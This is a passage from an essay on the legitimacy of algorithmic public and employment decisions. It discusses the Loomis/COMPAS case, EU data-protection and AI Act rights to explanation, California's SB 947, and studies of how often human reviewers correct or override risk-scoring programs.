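Several of the problems came from trade secrecy, and publishing the method would have solved them. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it might count being male as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with other men. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, but had refused a brief from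 Northpointe.

Other problems came from how the state used the program. Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff, not sentencing judges, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy on people in Wisconsin. Officials could have checked it without seeing the formula, by comparing old scores with later arrests. Analysts did this for 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

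Very little of the trouble came from an unfamiliar way of reasoning. An expert witness for Loomis compared COMPAS to an insurer who sorts drivers into groups by risk. The state's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. That can seem strange, but a judge who tells a defendant that young men like him usually end up back in court is also judging him by a group. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula short enough to print on one line, using only age and the number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

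The Loomis case is therefore weak evidence for Danaher's fear that public decisions will pass beyond human understanding. If COMPAS had been a large neural network, the judges would have learned almost nothing from its published weights. The US Supreme Court might have said more about what defendants can demand. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* shows that Loomis asked the Court to consider the questions of secrecy and of sex and race, but it declined to hear the case in June 2017.

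### What the law requires

Under European law, people's rights depend partly on how an authority or company reached its decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A council would more often rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards.

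In December 2023, the EU's highest court narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which might let an organisation avoid the rule by having somebody sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the ruling did not settle how much a person can learn about the logic behind the score.

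That question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The firm that produced the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

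The Court of Justice ruled that the firm must explain, in a form she could understand, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A complicated formula alone isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Nobody with authority over Loomis's sentence had the chance to review such information.

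This ruling concerns the decision process mainly because a person needs to know how a decision was made to challenge the outcome. The word "actually" also matters for language models, since the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be the ones that produced it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a machine didn't act alone. It covers serious decisions that someone makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess credit, job applicants or entitlement to public benefits. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new law has postponed the duties on high-risk systems,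 to 2 December 2027 for the first group. Since Article 86 covers only decisions that use such systems, people probably can't rely on it before then.

California's new law on dismissals is stricter about process but gives workers less power to object. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer, including a public one, may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies primarily on one, it may not use the result unless a person corroborates it. The worker gets a written notice and can ask for a description of her data, but the law gives her no right to appeal to the employer. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), a broader bill that failed in 2025 would also have covered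 hiring and promotion.

The person who corroborates the result may use the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty tracking device records 14 late deliveries by a driver who was on time, and a program recommends dismissing him. A manager who opens the log and counts 14 late deliveries has arguably done what the law requires, though she might have found the mistake by calling a few customers.

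These laws require a human being at certain points, but none of them mentions brains or living tissue. The requirement is probably meant to give the affected person someone who can listen, look at other evidence and change the result, rather than to favor biological decision processes.

### Whether reviewers change anything

Danaher doubts that human review can preserve legitimacy. If nobody can interpret a program, the reviewer can't either, and if only specialists can, power passes to the specialists. But a reviewer doesn't always need to understand a program to catch its errors. She can read the father's file and form her own view, as a doctor does when giving a second opinion. Researchers can measure how often reviewers do this.

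In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's group but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the program was wrong about one person in ten, the clerks corrected less than a tenth of its errors, even assuming every change was right. By comparison, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk scores like those from COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. A low figure doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect program's results would need no changes, but few programs are perfect.

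Reviewers can also go back to deciding as they did before. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million cases and found that judges changed their practice at first, but released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits.

Overruling a program does not always improve the decision. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that simply requires a human decision will therefore do harm in some courtrooms and good in others.

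The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He warned that such policies can make a faulty program look safe. The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score with each call and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. Staff also had the caller's account of the family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A Californian manager who checks a dismissal using only the program's own data won't have that advantage.
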